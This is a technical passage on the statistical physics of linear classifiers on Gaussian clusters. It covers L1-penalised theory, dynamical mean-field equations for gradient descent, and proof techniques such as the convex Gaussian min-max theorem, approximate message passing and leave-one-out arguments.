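The order parameter $m$ is the average of $w_jv_j$ over the weights, $C$ is the average of $w_j^2$, and $V$ is the average of $\partial w_j/\partial b_j$. The ridge penalty gives $w_j=b_j/(\lambda+\tau)$ and the same three equations as before. With the L1 penalty, $w_j$ is zero when $|b_j|\le\lambda$, and otherwise it is $b_j$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$ and divided by $\tau$. The weights are no longer Gaussian, and the distribution of the entries of $v$ now matters. An L1 penalty helps when most of those entries are zero.

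In the third equation, the average of $\partial w_j/\partial b_j$ is now $f/\tau$, where $f$ is the fraction of nonzero weights, because only the nonzero weights respond to a small change in $b_j$. The equation becomes $\alpha\,\mathbb E[1-\mathcal P'_\gamma(h)] = f$. For the hinge loss, it follows that the number of examples at a margin of exactly 1 equals the number of nonzero weights. Linear programming gives the same count, since minimizing a hinge loss with an L1 penalty is a linear program and its solution generally lies at a corner of the feasible region.

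Huang and Zeng work out the L1 case for noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to both clusters. The variance of a fresh margin is then $w^\top\Sigma w/d$ in place of $\Delta C$. More importantly, the minimisation no longer separates into one problem per weight. The $d$ weights jointly minimise an objective with the quadratic term $w^\top\Sigma w$, which is a lasso problem (least squares with an L1 penalty) driven by Gaussian noise. It has no closed-form solution, so Huang and Zeng draw random noise vectors, solve the lasso problem for each, average the results, and alternate this with the one-dimensional averages over margins. The theory still yields a few order parameters, but finding them takes a $d$-dimensional computation.

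The correlated case is simpler with a ridge penalty. Loureiro and colleagues show that if the cluster covariances share their eigenvectors, the weight side of the calculation reduces to averages over the eigenvalues and over the components of the cluster centres along the eigenvectors. Each cluster has its own margin variance and susceptibility.

Huang and Zeng compared their L1 predictions with simulations of logistic regression in 1,000 dimensions with 500 examples. They tested four correlation patterns and simulated 500 data sets per setting. The predicted accuracy closely followed the simulated accuracy. Accuracy was highest for uncorrelated noise and lowest when correlations decayed slowly from one input to the next.

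They also used the equations to construct confidence intervals under an L1 penalty, which biases the weights towards zero and so makes ordinary intervals invalid. Adding a suitable multiple of $\sum_\mu |\ell'(x_\mu)|\,y_\mu\,\Sigma^{-1}X_\mu$ to the trained weights, where $X_\mu$ is the input and $x_\mu$ the trained margin of example $\mu$, gives corrected weights that equal the signal plus Gaussian noise of known size. Intervals built this way had close to their nominal 95% coverage. The theory takes $\Sigma$ as known, but in practice one has to estimate it first.

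A proof for general covariance may already exist, at least for the logistic loss, although Huang and Zeng describe it as an open problem. The theorem of Loureiro and colleagues covers strictly convex losses with an L1 penalty and general positive definite covariances, provided the equations have a unique solution. It seems to include the error curve in question.

The conclusion from the ridge table also fails when the noise is correlated. The best direction for classification is now $\Sigma^{-1}v$, but averaging estimates $v$. A very large ridge penalty therefore gives the wrong direction even with unlimited data, while the factor $\hat S^{-1}$ in least squares, which is so harmful for round clusters, becomes useful. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the High Dimensional Anisotropic Mixture Framework*, study squared loss with a ridge penalty on such mixtures without taking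 a limit. They find that, under mild assumptions on the covariance, solutions that fit the training labels exactly can have a lower test error than penalised solutions.

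## The dynamical mean-field calculation for gradient descent

Dynamical mean-field theory reduces the history of training to two coupled random processes, one for a typical weight and one for the output on a typical training example, to track the training and test errors as gradient descent approaches the minimum.

In *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model* (2017), Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues derived equations of this kind for a single-layer classifier whose weight vector has a fixed length. Their labels were random, so there was no test error to predict, and they left the numerical solution to later work. Mignacco and colleagues extended the derivation to Gaussian clusters, replaced the fixed length with a ridge penalty, and solved the equations. The equations below are for two balanced clusters and full-batch gradient descent, in which every step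 uses all $n$ examples. Mini-batches add another source of randomness to the same equations.

Multiplying each input by its label simplifies the notation. The result, $a_\mu = y_\mu x_\mu = v/\sqrt d + \sqrt\Delta\, z_\mu$, still has standard normal noise $z_\mu$, and every label is now +1. In each gradient step, weight $j$ changes by $\eta$ times the sum over examples $\mu$ of $-\ell'(r_\mu(t))\,a_{\mu j}/\sqrt d$, where $r_\mu(t)$ is the margin of example $\mu$ at time $t$.

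Each weight's update depends on all the other weights, because every margin contains all of them. The cavity method separates them by applying the leave-one-out idea from the earlier sections to the whole course of training. We add one weight, work out how everything else reacts, then use the fact that the new weight is no different from the others. The same argument works for one added example.

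### Adding one weight

Suppose we know how a classifier with $d$ weights trains, and we add one more coordinate, numbered 0, to every input and one more weight $w_0(t)$ to the classifier. This shifts the margin of example $\mu$ by about $\sqrt{\Delta/d}\; z_{\mu0}\, w_0(t)$, which is of order $1/\sqrt d$. That is too small to matter for any single example, but all $\alpha d$ examples contribute to the next update of $w_0$.

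The cluster centre contributes the same amount, $v_0/\sqrt d$, to the new coordinate of every example. After summing over examples, the centre's part of their combined push, called the signal, is $-\alpha\,\mathbb E[\ell'(r(t))]\,v_0$, where the average is over the training set.

The noise coordinates $z_{\mu0}$ also affect the new weight. They are independent of the margins that the examples would have had without it, so their contribution $u(t)$ is a sum of many independent terms and is Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The coordinates stay fixed during training, so $u$ is correlated across time. The covariance of $u(t)$ and $u(t')$ is $\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[\ell'(r(t))\,\ell'(r(t'))]$.

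Finally, $w_0$ changes the examples' margins, which in turn affect $w_0$. The shift in the margin of example $\mu$ at time $s$ changes the slope of its loss at a later time $t$. The shift contains the factor $z_{\mu0}$, and the slope acts on $w_0$ through the same coordinate, so this random coordinate enters squared and the contributions of different examples add up instead of cancelling. If $G(t,s)$ is the average change in an example's slope at time $t$ per unit shift of its margin at time $s$, the resulting push on $w_0$ at time $t$ is $-\alpha\Delta\sum_{s\le t} G(t,s)\,w_0(s)$. A shift in one example's margin also affects the slopes of other examples, but these effects involve products of unrelated coordinates and vanish in the limit.

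### Adding one example

Now leave the weights alone and add a training example with input $a_0$. Let $h(t)$ be the margin it would have at time $t$ if the classifier had trained without it. For that classifier it is a fresh example, so $h(t)$ is normal with mean $m(t)$ and variance $\Delta C(t,t)$. Its values at two times have covariance $\Delta C(t,t')$, where

$$C(t,t') = \frac{w(t)\cdot w(t')}{d}$$

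is the correlation function of the weights. At equal times it is the squared length per dimension that earlier sections wrote as $C$.

Training on the example adds a push of $-\ell'(r(s))\,a_{0j}/\sqrt d$ to weight $j$ at every step. The response function $\chi(t,s)$ measures how much of that push remains later. If we add a small amount to a weight during the step that starts at $s$, then $\chi(t,s)$ is the fraction of it still present in that weight at time $t$, on average over the weights. All of it is still present right after the step, so $\chi(s+\eta,s)=1$.

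Training on the example moves each weight by only about $1/\sqrt d$, but these movements line up along $a_0$, so their effects on the example's margin add up. Since $\|a_0\|^2/d$ is close to $\Delta$, they change the margin by $-\eta\Delta\sum_{s<t}\chi(t,s)\,\ell'(r(s))$. The slope $\ell'$ is negative for the logistic loss, so training on an example raises its margin above $h(t)$.

### The two processes

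Since the added weight and the added example are typical, we can drop their labels. With $v$ now standing for the entry of the true direction that belongs to the typical weight, the equations are

$$r(t) = h(t) - \eta\Delta\sum_{s<t}\chi(t,s)\,\ell'(r(s)),$$

$$w(t+\eta) = w(t) - \eta\left[\lambda w(t) + \alpha\,\mathbb E[\ell'(r(t))]\,v + \alpha\Delta\sum_{s\le t}G(t,s)\,w(s) - u(t)\right].$$

Both $h$ and $u$ are Gaussian processes, meaning random functions of time whose values at any set of times are jointly normal. The process for the example supplies the statistics that the process for the weight needs, and the other way round:

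| Quantity | Definition | Process that determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of $h$ | $m(t)=\mathbb E[v\,w(t)]$ | weight |
| Covariance of $h$ | $\Delta C(t,t')=\Delta\,\mathbb E[w(t)w(t')]$ | weight |
| Response of a weight | $\chi(t,s)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E[\partial w(t)/\partial u(s)]$ | weight |
| Covariance of $u$ | $\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[\ell'(r(t))\ell'(r(t'))]$ | example |
| Response of a slope | $G(t,s)=\mathbb E[\partial\ell'(r(t))/\partial h(s)]$ | example |

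This two-process layout follows *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026), with the mini-batch noise set to zero. Agoritsas et al. and Mignacco et al. write the margin's process as a differential equation instead of using $\chi$. When the step size $\eta$ goes to zero at fixed $t$, the sums become integrals and the equations describe gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent.

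The noise $u$ represents the effect of the training set's fixed noise on a single weight, since full-batch gradient descent has no randomness of its own. If the slopes of the losses change little between steps, $u$ also changes little and keeps pushing the weight in the same wrong direction, which is how overfitting enters the equations.

In the sum over $G$, the $s=t$ term has $G(t,t)=\mathbb E[\ell''(r(t))]$. For a convex loss, this term acts like an additional ridge penalty of strength $\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[\ell''(r(t))]$, and Mignacco and colleagues point out that training generates it even when $\lambda=0$. With squared loss in the running example, its strength is 1. The terms with $s<t$ are the weight's memory, and they usually work against this penalty. Raising an example's margin at time $s$ reduces the example's contribution to the gradient, which leaves its margin a little lower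 later, so $G(t,s)$ is typically negative. These terms then push the weight towards its earlier values.

With a ridge penalty the process for the weight is linear, so the response function has a recursion of its own and needs no averaging:

$$\chi(t+\eta,s) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\chi(t,s) - \eta\alpha\Delta\sum_{s<s'\le t}G(t,s')\,\chi(s',s).$$

The overlap $m$ also has a simple equation. Mignacco and colleagues write it in a form that follows directly from projecting the gradient step onto $v$:

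$$m(t+\eta) = m(t) - \eta\Big[\lambda m(t) + \alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(1+\sqrt\Delta\,\zeta)\,\ell'(r(t))\big]\Big].$$

Here $\zeta$ is the example's noise along the true direction, a standard normal variable whose covariance with $h(t)$ is $\sqrt\Delta\, m(t)$. The factor $1+\sqrt\Delta\,\zeta$ is the example's position along that direction, and it is negative for points that noise has moved across the ideal boundary. These points make up 7.9% of the training set in the running example. With a loss that always decreases, such as the logistic loss, they push $m$ down while all the others push it up. As the other examples reach large margins, where the loss is flatter, the misplaced points gain relative influence.

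### Reading off the errors

Once the processes are known, three formulas give the state of training at time $t$:

- training loss per dimension, without the penalty: $\alpha\,\mathbb E[\ell(r(t))]$
- training error: the probability that $r(t)<0$
- test error: the probability that $h(t)<0$, which is $Q\big(m(t)/\sqrt{\Delta C(t,t)}\big)$

The training and test errors differ only because $r(t)$ and $h(t)$ differ by a sum over past slopes of the loss. We could therefore estimate the test error partway through training, without held-out data, by adding $\eta\Delta\sum_{s<t}\chi(t,s)\,\ell'(r(s))$ back to every training margin.

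*Decoupled Descent* (2026) builds a correction of this kind into the algorithm. Under gradient descent, the training error is a biased estimate of the test error, and the bias grows during training. The modified algorithm is based on approximate message passing, an iterative method whose correction term cancels the memory of earlier steps. For a set of idealised high-dimensional problems, its training error equals its test error at every step in the limit, so one can stop training where the training error is lowest. It also reached a lower test error than gradient descent on an XOR classification task.

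### The first gradient step

Start from $w(0)=0$, with any loss whose slope at zero is $-g$. All margins are zero, so every example pushes with the same force. The sum over $G$ multiplies $w(0)$ and vanishes, which leaves

$$w(\eta) = \eta\,\big(\alpha g\, v + u(0)\big), \qquad u(0)\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\alpha\Delta g^2).$$

Hence $m=\eta g\alpha$ and $C=\eta^2g^2(\alpha^2+\alpha\Delta)$. For the typical training example, $\chi(\eta,0)=1$ gives $r(\eta)=h(\eta)+\eta g\Delta$. The mean training margin is $\eta g(\alpha+\Delta)$, and the example's own contribution to it is $\Delta$ relative to $\alpha$ from the signal. The step size and the slope cancel from both errors:

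$$\text{test error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\Delta(\alpha^2+\alpha\Delta)}}\right), \qquad \text{training error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\alpha+\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta(\alpha^2+\alpha\Delta)}}\right).$$

At $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.5$ these are $Q(1.265)\approx0.103$ and $Q(1.58)\approx0.057$, the values for the averaging classifier.

Weights that start at random keep some of their initial noise. Take squared loss with $\eta=0.2$ and no ridge penalty, and let the starting weights have variance $\omega$. The signal is the same as before, but

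$$C(\eta,\eta) = (1-\eta\alpha\Delta)^2\omega + \eta^2\big[\alpha^2+\alpha\Delta(1+\Delta\omega)\big].$$

Initial weights with a variance of 0.01 raise the test error after one step from 0.103 to about 0.107, and a variance of 1 raises it to about 0.27. The initial weights affect the error directly and also by making the examples contribute unequally to the gradient.

### The second step, with the same examples

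At the second step gradient descent uses examples that have already shaped the weights. The margin of one of them becomes

$$r(2\eta) = h(2\eta) - \eta\Delta\big[\ell'(r(\eta)) + \chi(2\eta,0)\,\ell'(r(0))\big],$$

with $\chi(2\eta,0)=1-\eta\lambda-\eta\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[\ell''(r(\eta))]$. The part with $\chi(2\eta,0)$ is the memory term. An example that entered training only at the second step would not have it.

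With squared loss, zero initial weights, and the same $\eta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0$, the example's push in the first step raises its margin by $\eta\Delta=0.1$. The response $\chi(2\eta,0)$ is 0.8, so 0.08 of this remains after the second step. The example's push in the second step adds $0.1\,(1-r(\eta))$, which averages 0.05. After both steps, the mean margin is 0.65 for training examples and 0.52 for test examples.

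Reusing the examples also affects the weights. The two noise terms $u(0)$ and $u(\eta)$ have a correlation of about 0.85 because the same noise vectors produce both. If the second step used 2,000 fresh examples in 1,000 dimensions, the correlation would be zero. The signal would also be stronger, because fresh examples have lower margins and steeper slopes. The table compares the two cases.

| State of training | $m$ | $C$ | Test error | Training error |
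| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first step | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.103 | 0.057 |
| After the second step, same examples | 0.52 | 0.342 | 0.104 | 0.044 |
| After the second step, fresh examples | 0.56 | 0.358 | 0.093 | – |

With reused examples, the training error keeps falling after the test error has started to rise. For squared loss, one can check the calculation independently by writing the weights after two steps as a polynomial in the data matrix and using the known moments of random matrices. This gives the same $m$, $C$ and spread of training margins.

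The memory term for the weight, $G(\eta,0)\,w(0)$, is zero here only because training started from zero. For a random start, it adds $\eta^2\alpha\Delta^2 w(0) = 0.02\,w(0)$ to the weight, because the initial weight contributes to the margins at the start and this contribution returns through their slopes one step later.

For squared loss, all margins stay Gaussian, and such hand calculations could continue for a few more steps. With the logistic loss, $r(2\eta)$ contains a nonlinear function of $r(\eta)$, so $r(2\eta)$ is no longer Gaussian. The training error is then no longer a single value of $Q$, and one has to sample the process to estimate it.

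### Where the process comes to rest

The dynamical equations should reproduce the replica result at the end of training, and for a convex loss with a ridge penalty they do. Suppose that the weights have stopped moving and that the effects of early steps have died out. Every slope in the sum for $r(t)$ is then the same, and the responses add up to one number, $V=\eta\sum_{s<t}\chi(t,s)$. What remains is

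$$r = h - \Delta V\,\ell'(r).$$

This equation defines the proximal operator, so $r=\mathcal P_\gamma(h)$ with $\gamma=\Delta V$. The susceptibility $V$ of the replica calculation is the total response of a weight to a small constant push. In the process for the weight, the sum of $G(t,s)$ over all $s$ becomes $\mathbb E[1-\mathcal P'_\gamma(h)]/\gamma$, and averaging recovers the three equations for $m$, $C$ and $V$. This derivation doesn't use replicas, but it assumes that training converges to a limit that doesn't depend on the initialization.

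Squared loss shows how long that takes. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, a tutorial that works through the cavity argument for linear regression, show that the response function in that case depends only on the time difference and encodes the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. Translated to the two clusters with small steps and no penalty,

$$\chi(t,s) = \int \rho(x)\,e^{-x(t-s)}\,dx ,$$

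where $\rho$ is the density of the eigenvalues $x$ of $\alpha\hat S$, and $\hat S$ is the sample covariance of the noise. In the running example $x$ runs from about 0.09 to 2.9. The fastest directions settle within a time of about 0.3 and the slowest need about 12, which is 60 steps at $\eta=0.2$. The slow directions are the ones that fully trained least squares magnifies. Stopping early leaves them mostly untouched, much as a ridge penalty does. Integrating $\chi$ over time gives the average of $1/x$, which is 2, the value of $V$ in the replica calculation.

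When $\alpha<1$, the data don't span every direction. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the response function then levels off at $1-\alpha$. Without a penalty, gradient descent doesn't change the weights along the directions with no data, so the final weights depend on the initial ones.

### The same equations from an integral over histories

Mignacco and colleagues use another derivation, which stays closer to the replica calculation. It integrates over every conceivable history of the weights and uses delta functions to keep only the one that gradient descent produces:

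$$Z_{\rm dyn} = \int \prod_{t} dw(t+\eta)\;\delta\big(w(t+\eta)-w(t)+\eta\nabla\mathcal L(w(t))\big).$$

Each step determines the next, so a given starting point and training set allow exactly one trajectory. Integrating over the last step gives a factor of one, as does integrating over each earlier step, working back to the start. Therefore $Z_{\rm dyn}=1$ for every training set.

Because the normalizing constant always equals one, we don't have to average its logarithm and so don't need replicas. We can average the integral directly over the data. To predict a quantity, we insert it into the integral before averaging.

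A Fourier integral with an auxiliary variable $\hat w(t)$ replaces each delta function, and similar variables enforce the definition of each margin. The noise in the data then appears only linearly in the exponent, so the Gaussian average is elementary. This average couples different times, just as it coupled different copies of the weights in the replica calculation. After averaging, the weights appear only in $m(t)$ and in the products $w(t)\cdot w(t')/d$ and $w(t)\cdot\hat w(s)/d$. The products $w(t)\cdot\hat w(s)/d$ give the response function, up to a factor of $i$. Products of two auxiliary variables average to zero at the saddle point.

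The resulting exponent is $d$ times a function of these few quantities, and for large $d$ its saddle point dominates. Mignacco and colleagues shorten the algebra with a notation from supersymmetry that combines $w(t)$ and $\hat w(t)$ into one object. In that notation the exponent has the same three parts as in the replica calculation: half the logarithm of a determinant of overlaps, a part from the dynamics and the penalty, and $\alpha$ times the logarithm of an average for one example. At the saddle point, this average becomes an average over the random process $r(t)$.

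The calculation also needs no assumption like replica symmetry. The two-time functions in these equations, called kernels, depend only on earlier times, so the starting distribution determines them step by step and the solution is unique. The derivation is still heuristic, because it applies the saddle-point method to an integral over whole histories. Agoritsas and colleagues derived the equations for their model by both the cavity and path-integral methods and got the same result.

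### Solving the equations on a computer

Each process depends on averages over the other, so Mignacco and colleagues solve the equations by repeated guessing:

1. Guess the kernels and $m(t)$ for the whole training period.
2. Draw many sample histories of the random process under this guess.
3. Average over the histories to get new values for the kernels and for $m(t)$.
4. Mix the new values with the old ones and return to the sampling, until the kernels stop changing.

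The mixing, or damping, prevents large oscillations between rounds. They credit Eissfeller and Opper with the first implementation, in 1992. To compare the results with gradient descent at a finite learning rate, they set the time step of the equations equal to that learning rate.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi still used this scheme in 2026. For logistic regression at $\alpha=2$, they drew 8,000 histories per round with a time step of 0.05, gave the new estimate a weight of 0.8, and needed around 10 rounds. A training error near 0.05 estimated from 8,000 histories has a standard error of about 0.0024 from sampling alone. The test error is less noisy because it depends on the histories only through $m$ and $C$.

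Training time is the main limit on this approach. A calculation with $T$ steps stores kernels with $T^2$ entries. Stepping one history forward takes about $T^2$ operations, because every step sums over the whole past. Computing the response $G(t,s)$ takes about $T^3$, because every pair of times needs a sum over the times in between. In *DYNAMITE*, Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026) give the same cubic scaling in computing time and quadratic scaling in memory for equations of this type on a uniform time grid.

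Lang and colleagues avoid this with an uneven grid. Their solver stores the kernels at a fixed set of ratios $s/t$, spaced closely near 0 and 1 and more widely in between. It takes longer steps as the dynamics slow down, and it drops stored times whose values it can recover by interpolation. Computing time grows linearly with training time, and in their tests memory grew roughly as the cube root of training time. Reliable calculations on uniform grids had reached training times of about 1,000, while the new solver reaches about 10 million.

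These benchmarks use spherical $p$-spin models, which are models of glasses, rather than classifiers. The difference matters because the correlation and response functions of a $p$-spin model obey closed equations that require no sampling. The same holds for a classifier with squared loss. With the logistic loss, one still has to sample the process for the margin, and sampling noise limits the accuracy. For slowly ageing glassy systems, Lang and colleagues estimate that a stable solution up to time $t$ needs relative errors well below $1/t$. Sampling error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of sampled histories, so meeting that standard at $t = 1{,}000$ would take more than a million histories. With a convex loss and a ridge penalty, the dynamics relax exponentially and much larger errors are tolerable.

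Small mini-batches can reduce the compute needed for the calculation. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, note that an example then affects the weights only in occasional jumps, a handful per pass through the data, so its process is faster to simulate than under gradient flow.

### What the derivation assumes

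The starting weights must be independent of the training set. Otherwise the new example's input is not independent of the weights that trained without it, and $h(t)$ is not a fresh margin. Mignacco and colleagues also require the starting weights to be independent of each other, as they are when drawn from independent Gaussians or all set to zero. Starting from weights that another method fitted to the same data violates the assumption of independence from the training set, unless the equations include that fitting as part of the history. Starting from the averaging classifier causes no problem because it is one gradient step from zero. Agoritsas and colleagues allow one start that depends on the data, a draw from the Gibbs distribution of the same objective, but it needs a separate cavity argument for the initial state and adds terms to the process.

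The number of steps, or the training time $t$ for gradient flow, must stay fixed as $d$ goes to infinity. At each step, the calculation drops corrections that vanish as $d$ grows, but these could add up if training also gets longer with $d$. The resting state described above is therefore found by taking $d$ to infinity first and then the training time.

The loss has to be smooth because the responses are derivatives of its slope. The logistic and squared losses qualify. The hinge loss does not, because its slope jumps at margin 1, which makes its second derivative infinite there and zero everywhere else. Nishiyama and Imaizumi require the slope and its first two derivatives to change at a bounded rate. Their own logistic example falls outside these conditions because the label is determined by a teacher's output plus noise, and it flips abruptly as that output crosses a threshold. They handle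 the missing derivative with Gaussian integration by parts, which they describe as heuristic.

The examples must also be independent. The cavity argument includes an example's effect on its own margin but neglects its effect on any other single margin. If the training set contains every example twice, each copy moves the other's margin as much as its own, so the equation for $r(t)$ misses half of the shift. Gaussian noise is less essential. Nishiyama and Imaizumi assume only independent input entries with mean zero, equal variance and light tails.

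## Proofs for the fully trained classifier

The proofs for convex losses derive the same equations for $m$, $C$ and $V$ as the replica method, without using replicas. They compare the training problem with a simpler random one, analyse an algorithm that converges to the minimiser, or remove one example and bound the effect.

### Gaussian comparison

With $d=1000$ and $n=2000$, the noise in the training set consists of two million random numbers. Gaussian comparison replaces them with 3,000. It starts by writing the convex loss as an upper envelope of straight lines,

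$$\ell(r)=\max_u\{ur-\ell^*(u)\},$$

where $\ell^*$ is called the convex conjugate of $\ell$. Training then becomes a minimisation over the weights $w$ and a maximisation over one number $u_\mu$ per example. The margin of example $\mu$ is $m+\sqrt{\Delta/d}\;z_\mu\cdot w$, so the noise matrix $Z$, with rows $z_\mu$, enters only through $u^\top Zw$. An inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1985 compares this problem with one that has a different random term:

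$$u^\top Z w \quad\longrightarrow\quad \|w\|\,s\cdot u+\|u\|\,g\cdot w ,$$

where $s$ and $g$ are independent vectors of $n$ and $d$ standard normal entries.

Both terms are Gaussian for fixed $u$ and $w$. If we add $\zeta\|u\|\|w\|$ to the original term, with $\zeta$ another standard normal variable, their variances agree. For two different choices $(u,w)$ and $(u',w')$, the covariance of the original term is then larger by

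$$(\|u\|\|u'\|-u\cdot u')(\|w\|\|w'\|-w\cdot w')\ \ge 0 ,$$

which is zero when $w=w'$. At any single $w$ the two problems therefore look the same, but across different $w$ the values in the original problem are more alike. A minimum over values that rise and fall together tends to be higher than a minimum over values that vary separately. Hence, for any level $c$, the chance that the original minimum lies below $c$ is at most twice the chance for the replacement. The factor of two is the price of removing $\zeta$, which is negative half the time.

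We can solve the replacement almost by hand. Fix $m$ and $C$. The vector $s$ turns the mean margin $m$ into $h_\mu=m+\sqrt{\Delta C}\,s_\mu$, which has the distribution of a fresh margin. The best $w$ points its free part, the part at right angles to $v$, directly against $g$. This contributes $-\sqrt{\Delta(C-m^2)}\,\|u\|/\sqrt d$ to the objective per dimension. The norm $\|u\|$ still ties the examples together, but the identity $-ab=\max_{\gamma>0}\{-\gamma b^2/2-a^2/(2\gamma)\}$ separates them at the cost of one extra number $\gamma$. Each example is left with the problem

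$$\max_u\Big\{uh-\ell^*(u)-\frac{\gamma u^2}{2}\Big\}=\min_x\Big\{\ell(x)+\frac{(x-h)^2}{2\gamma}\Big\},$$

whose solution $x$ is the proximal operator $\mathcal P_\gamma(h)$. Averaging over the examples gives exactly the function of $m$, $C$ and $V$ from the replica calculation, with $\gamma=\Delta V$.

So far we have only a lower bound on the training objective. Convexity also gives us an upper bound, because it lets us exchange the minimum and the maximum and apply Gordon's inequality to the resulting problem. Together, the two bounds form the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT).

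The theorem concerns the minimum value, but the test error depends on where the minimum is. Mignacco and colleagues locate the minimum by using the lower bound a second time. The overall minimum converges to the lowest value of the limiting function. In any closed region of $(m,C)$ that excludes the best pair, the objective stays above that value by a fixed amount, with probability tending to one. The minimiser must therefore have the predicted $m$ and $C$, and the test error follows from the exact formula. Their theorem also covers clusters of unequal size.

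In the teacher-student model the labels depend on the inputs, so $Z$ is not independent of the labels. But the labels depend only on the input component along the teacher, so the comparison applies to the remaining components. A fresh margin then has the form $m|s|+\sqrt{C-m^2}\,g$, where $s$ and $g$ are independent standard normals. Aubin and colleagues proved the corresponding equations for any convex loss with a ridge penalty.

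*The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) uses the CGMT for a teacher with noisy labels, where the probability of a +1 label rises smoothly with the teacher's output. The penalty can be any convex function that is a sum of terms, one for each weight, including L1. Six equations determine the limit, and the theorem assumes that they have a unique solution. With a ridge penalty or no penalty, the six equations reduce to three.

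### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) is an algorithm for finding the minimiser, designed so that one can calculate its errors at every step. As before, let $a_\mu=y_\mu x_\mu$ be an input multiplied by its label. For two round clusters and a ridge penalty, one step is

$$\omega_\mu(t)=\frac{w(t)\cdot a_\mu}{\sqrt d}-\gamma_t\,g_\mu(t-1),\qquad g_\mu(t)=\frac{\mathcal P_{\gamma_t}(\omega_\mu(t))-\omega_\mu(t)}{\gamma_t},$$

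$$w(t+1)=\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau_t}\left[\tau_t\,w(t)+\sum_{\mu}g_\mu(t)\,\frac{a_\mu}{\sqrt d}\right].$$

Here $\tau_t$ is $\alpha\Delta/\gamma_t$ times the average of $1-\mathcal P'_{\gamma_t}(\omega_\mu(t))$ over the examples, and $\gamma_{t+1}=\Delta/(\lambda+\tau_t)$. The algorithm starts with $g_\mu(-1)=0$.

The term $-\gamma_t g_\mu(t-1)$ is the Onsager correction. In the previous step, example $\mu$ moved the weights along its own input by an amount proportional to $g_\mu(t-1)$. Since $\|a_\mu\|^2/d\approx\Delta$, this adds $\gamma_t g_\mu(t-1)$ to the example's current margin, and the correction subtracts it. The term $\tau_t w(t)$ makes the corresponding correction to the weights. Together, the two terms cancel the memory of all earlier steps, so $\omega_\mu(t)$ behaves like the margin of a fresh example, normal with mean $m_t$ and variance $\Delta C_t$. Gradient descent has no such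 terms, so its equations need kernels over pairs of times.

Without memory, two numbers are enough to follow the algorithm:

$$m_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha\,\mathbb E[g]}{\lambda+\tau_t},\qquad C_{t+1}=m_{t+1}^2+\frac{\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[g^2]}{(\lambda+\tau_t)^2},$$

where the averages are over a normal $\omega$ with mean $m_t$ and variance $\Delta C_t$. This recursion is called state evolution. If $m$, $C$ and $\gamma$ stop changing, it turns into the three replica equations.

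If the algorithm's iterates stop changing, they have reached the minimiser. The equation for $\omega_\mu$ then implies that the training margin equals $\mathcal P_\gamma(\omega_\mu)$, so $g_\mu$ is minus the slope of the loss at that margin. In the equation for $w$, the $\tau$ terms cancel, leaving $\lambda w=\sum_\mu g_\mu a_\mu/\sqrt d$, the condition for zero gradient.

The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. In the running example with squared loss and no penalty, $\gamma_t$ tends to 1, and with $\gamma=1$ the overlap obeys $m_{t+1}=2(1-m_t)$. Its fixed point is the correct value, $2/3$, but every step doubles the distance from it. This doesn't matter much for a proof, because nobody has to run the algorithm. It can therefore start from weights that require knowing $v$, namely $mv$ plus Gaussian noise, with the replica values of $m$ and $C$. State evolution then keeps both constant.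 The weights still change from step to step, but each step multiplies their mean squared change by at most $\alpha\,\mathbb E[(1-\mathcal P'_\gamma(h))^2]$, which is one half in this example. The changes shrink if this factor is below one, which is also exactly the condition for the replica-symmetric solution to be stable.

Weights that barely move could still be far from the minimum, and the proof must rule this out. A ridge penalty is enough, because a gradient of length $\epsilon$ then puts the weights within $\epsilon/\lambda$ of the minimiser. Maleki and colleagues trace this strategy to Bayati and Montanari and note that the convergence step often needs strong convexity, meaning curvature bounded away from zero, or a restricted form of it. This step is the hard part in practice. Aubin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not know how to prove that AMP leads to the minimiser in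 their setting, so they used Gaussian comparison instead.

For more than two classes, AMP has the advantage over comparison arguments. A classifier for $K$ classes has $K$ weight vectors, and losses such as cross-entropy (the logistic loss for several classes) couple them. If the clusters also have different covariances, no single overlap describes how the weights correlate with the noise. Loureiro and colleagues found that existing comparison arguments could not handle this combination, so they built an AMP algorithm with matrix variables and used it to prove the error formulas for any fixed number of Gaussian clusters with general covariances. Their theorem assumes that the fixed point of the equations exists and is unique, so anyone applying it to a new case must check this.

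### Leave-one-out

The earlier sections used the leave-one-out argument as a heuristic. To make it a proof, one has to bound what it neglects. Let $w_{-\mu}$ be the weights fitted without example $\mu$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of that reduced objective at its minimum. A natural guess for the full fit is

$$\tilde w=w_{-\mu}-\ell'(x_\mu)\,H^{-1}\frac{a_\mu}{\sqrt d},\qquad x_\mu=h_\mu-\gamma_\mu\,\ell'(x_\mu),\qquad \gamma_\mu=\frac{a_\mu^\top H^{-1}a_\mu}{d}.$$

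The removed example is independent of $H$, so $\gamma_\mu$ is close to $\Delta$ times the average diagonal entry of $H^{-1}$, whichever example we remove. This product is $\Delta V$, and the equation for $x_\mu$ defines the proximal operator.

The guess would be exact if the losses of the other examples were quadratic. When they are not, adding example $\mu$ shifts each of their margins by about $1/\sqrt d$, and the quadratic approximation gets each new slope wrong by about $1/d$. Summed over all the examples, these errors leave a gradient of length about $1/\sqrt d$ at the guess. By the same strong-convexity argument as for AMP, the true minimiser is then about $1/\sqrt d$ away from the guess, which is small compared with the order-one distance that the weights moved when the example was added. A parallel argument removes one input dimension instead of one example and gives the distribution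 of a single weight. Together, the two arguments give a closed set of equations.

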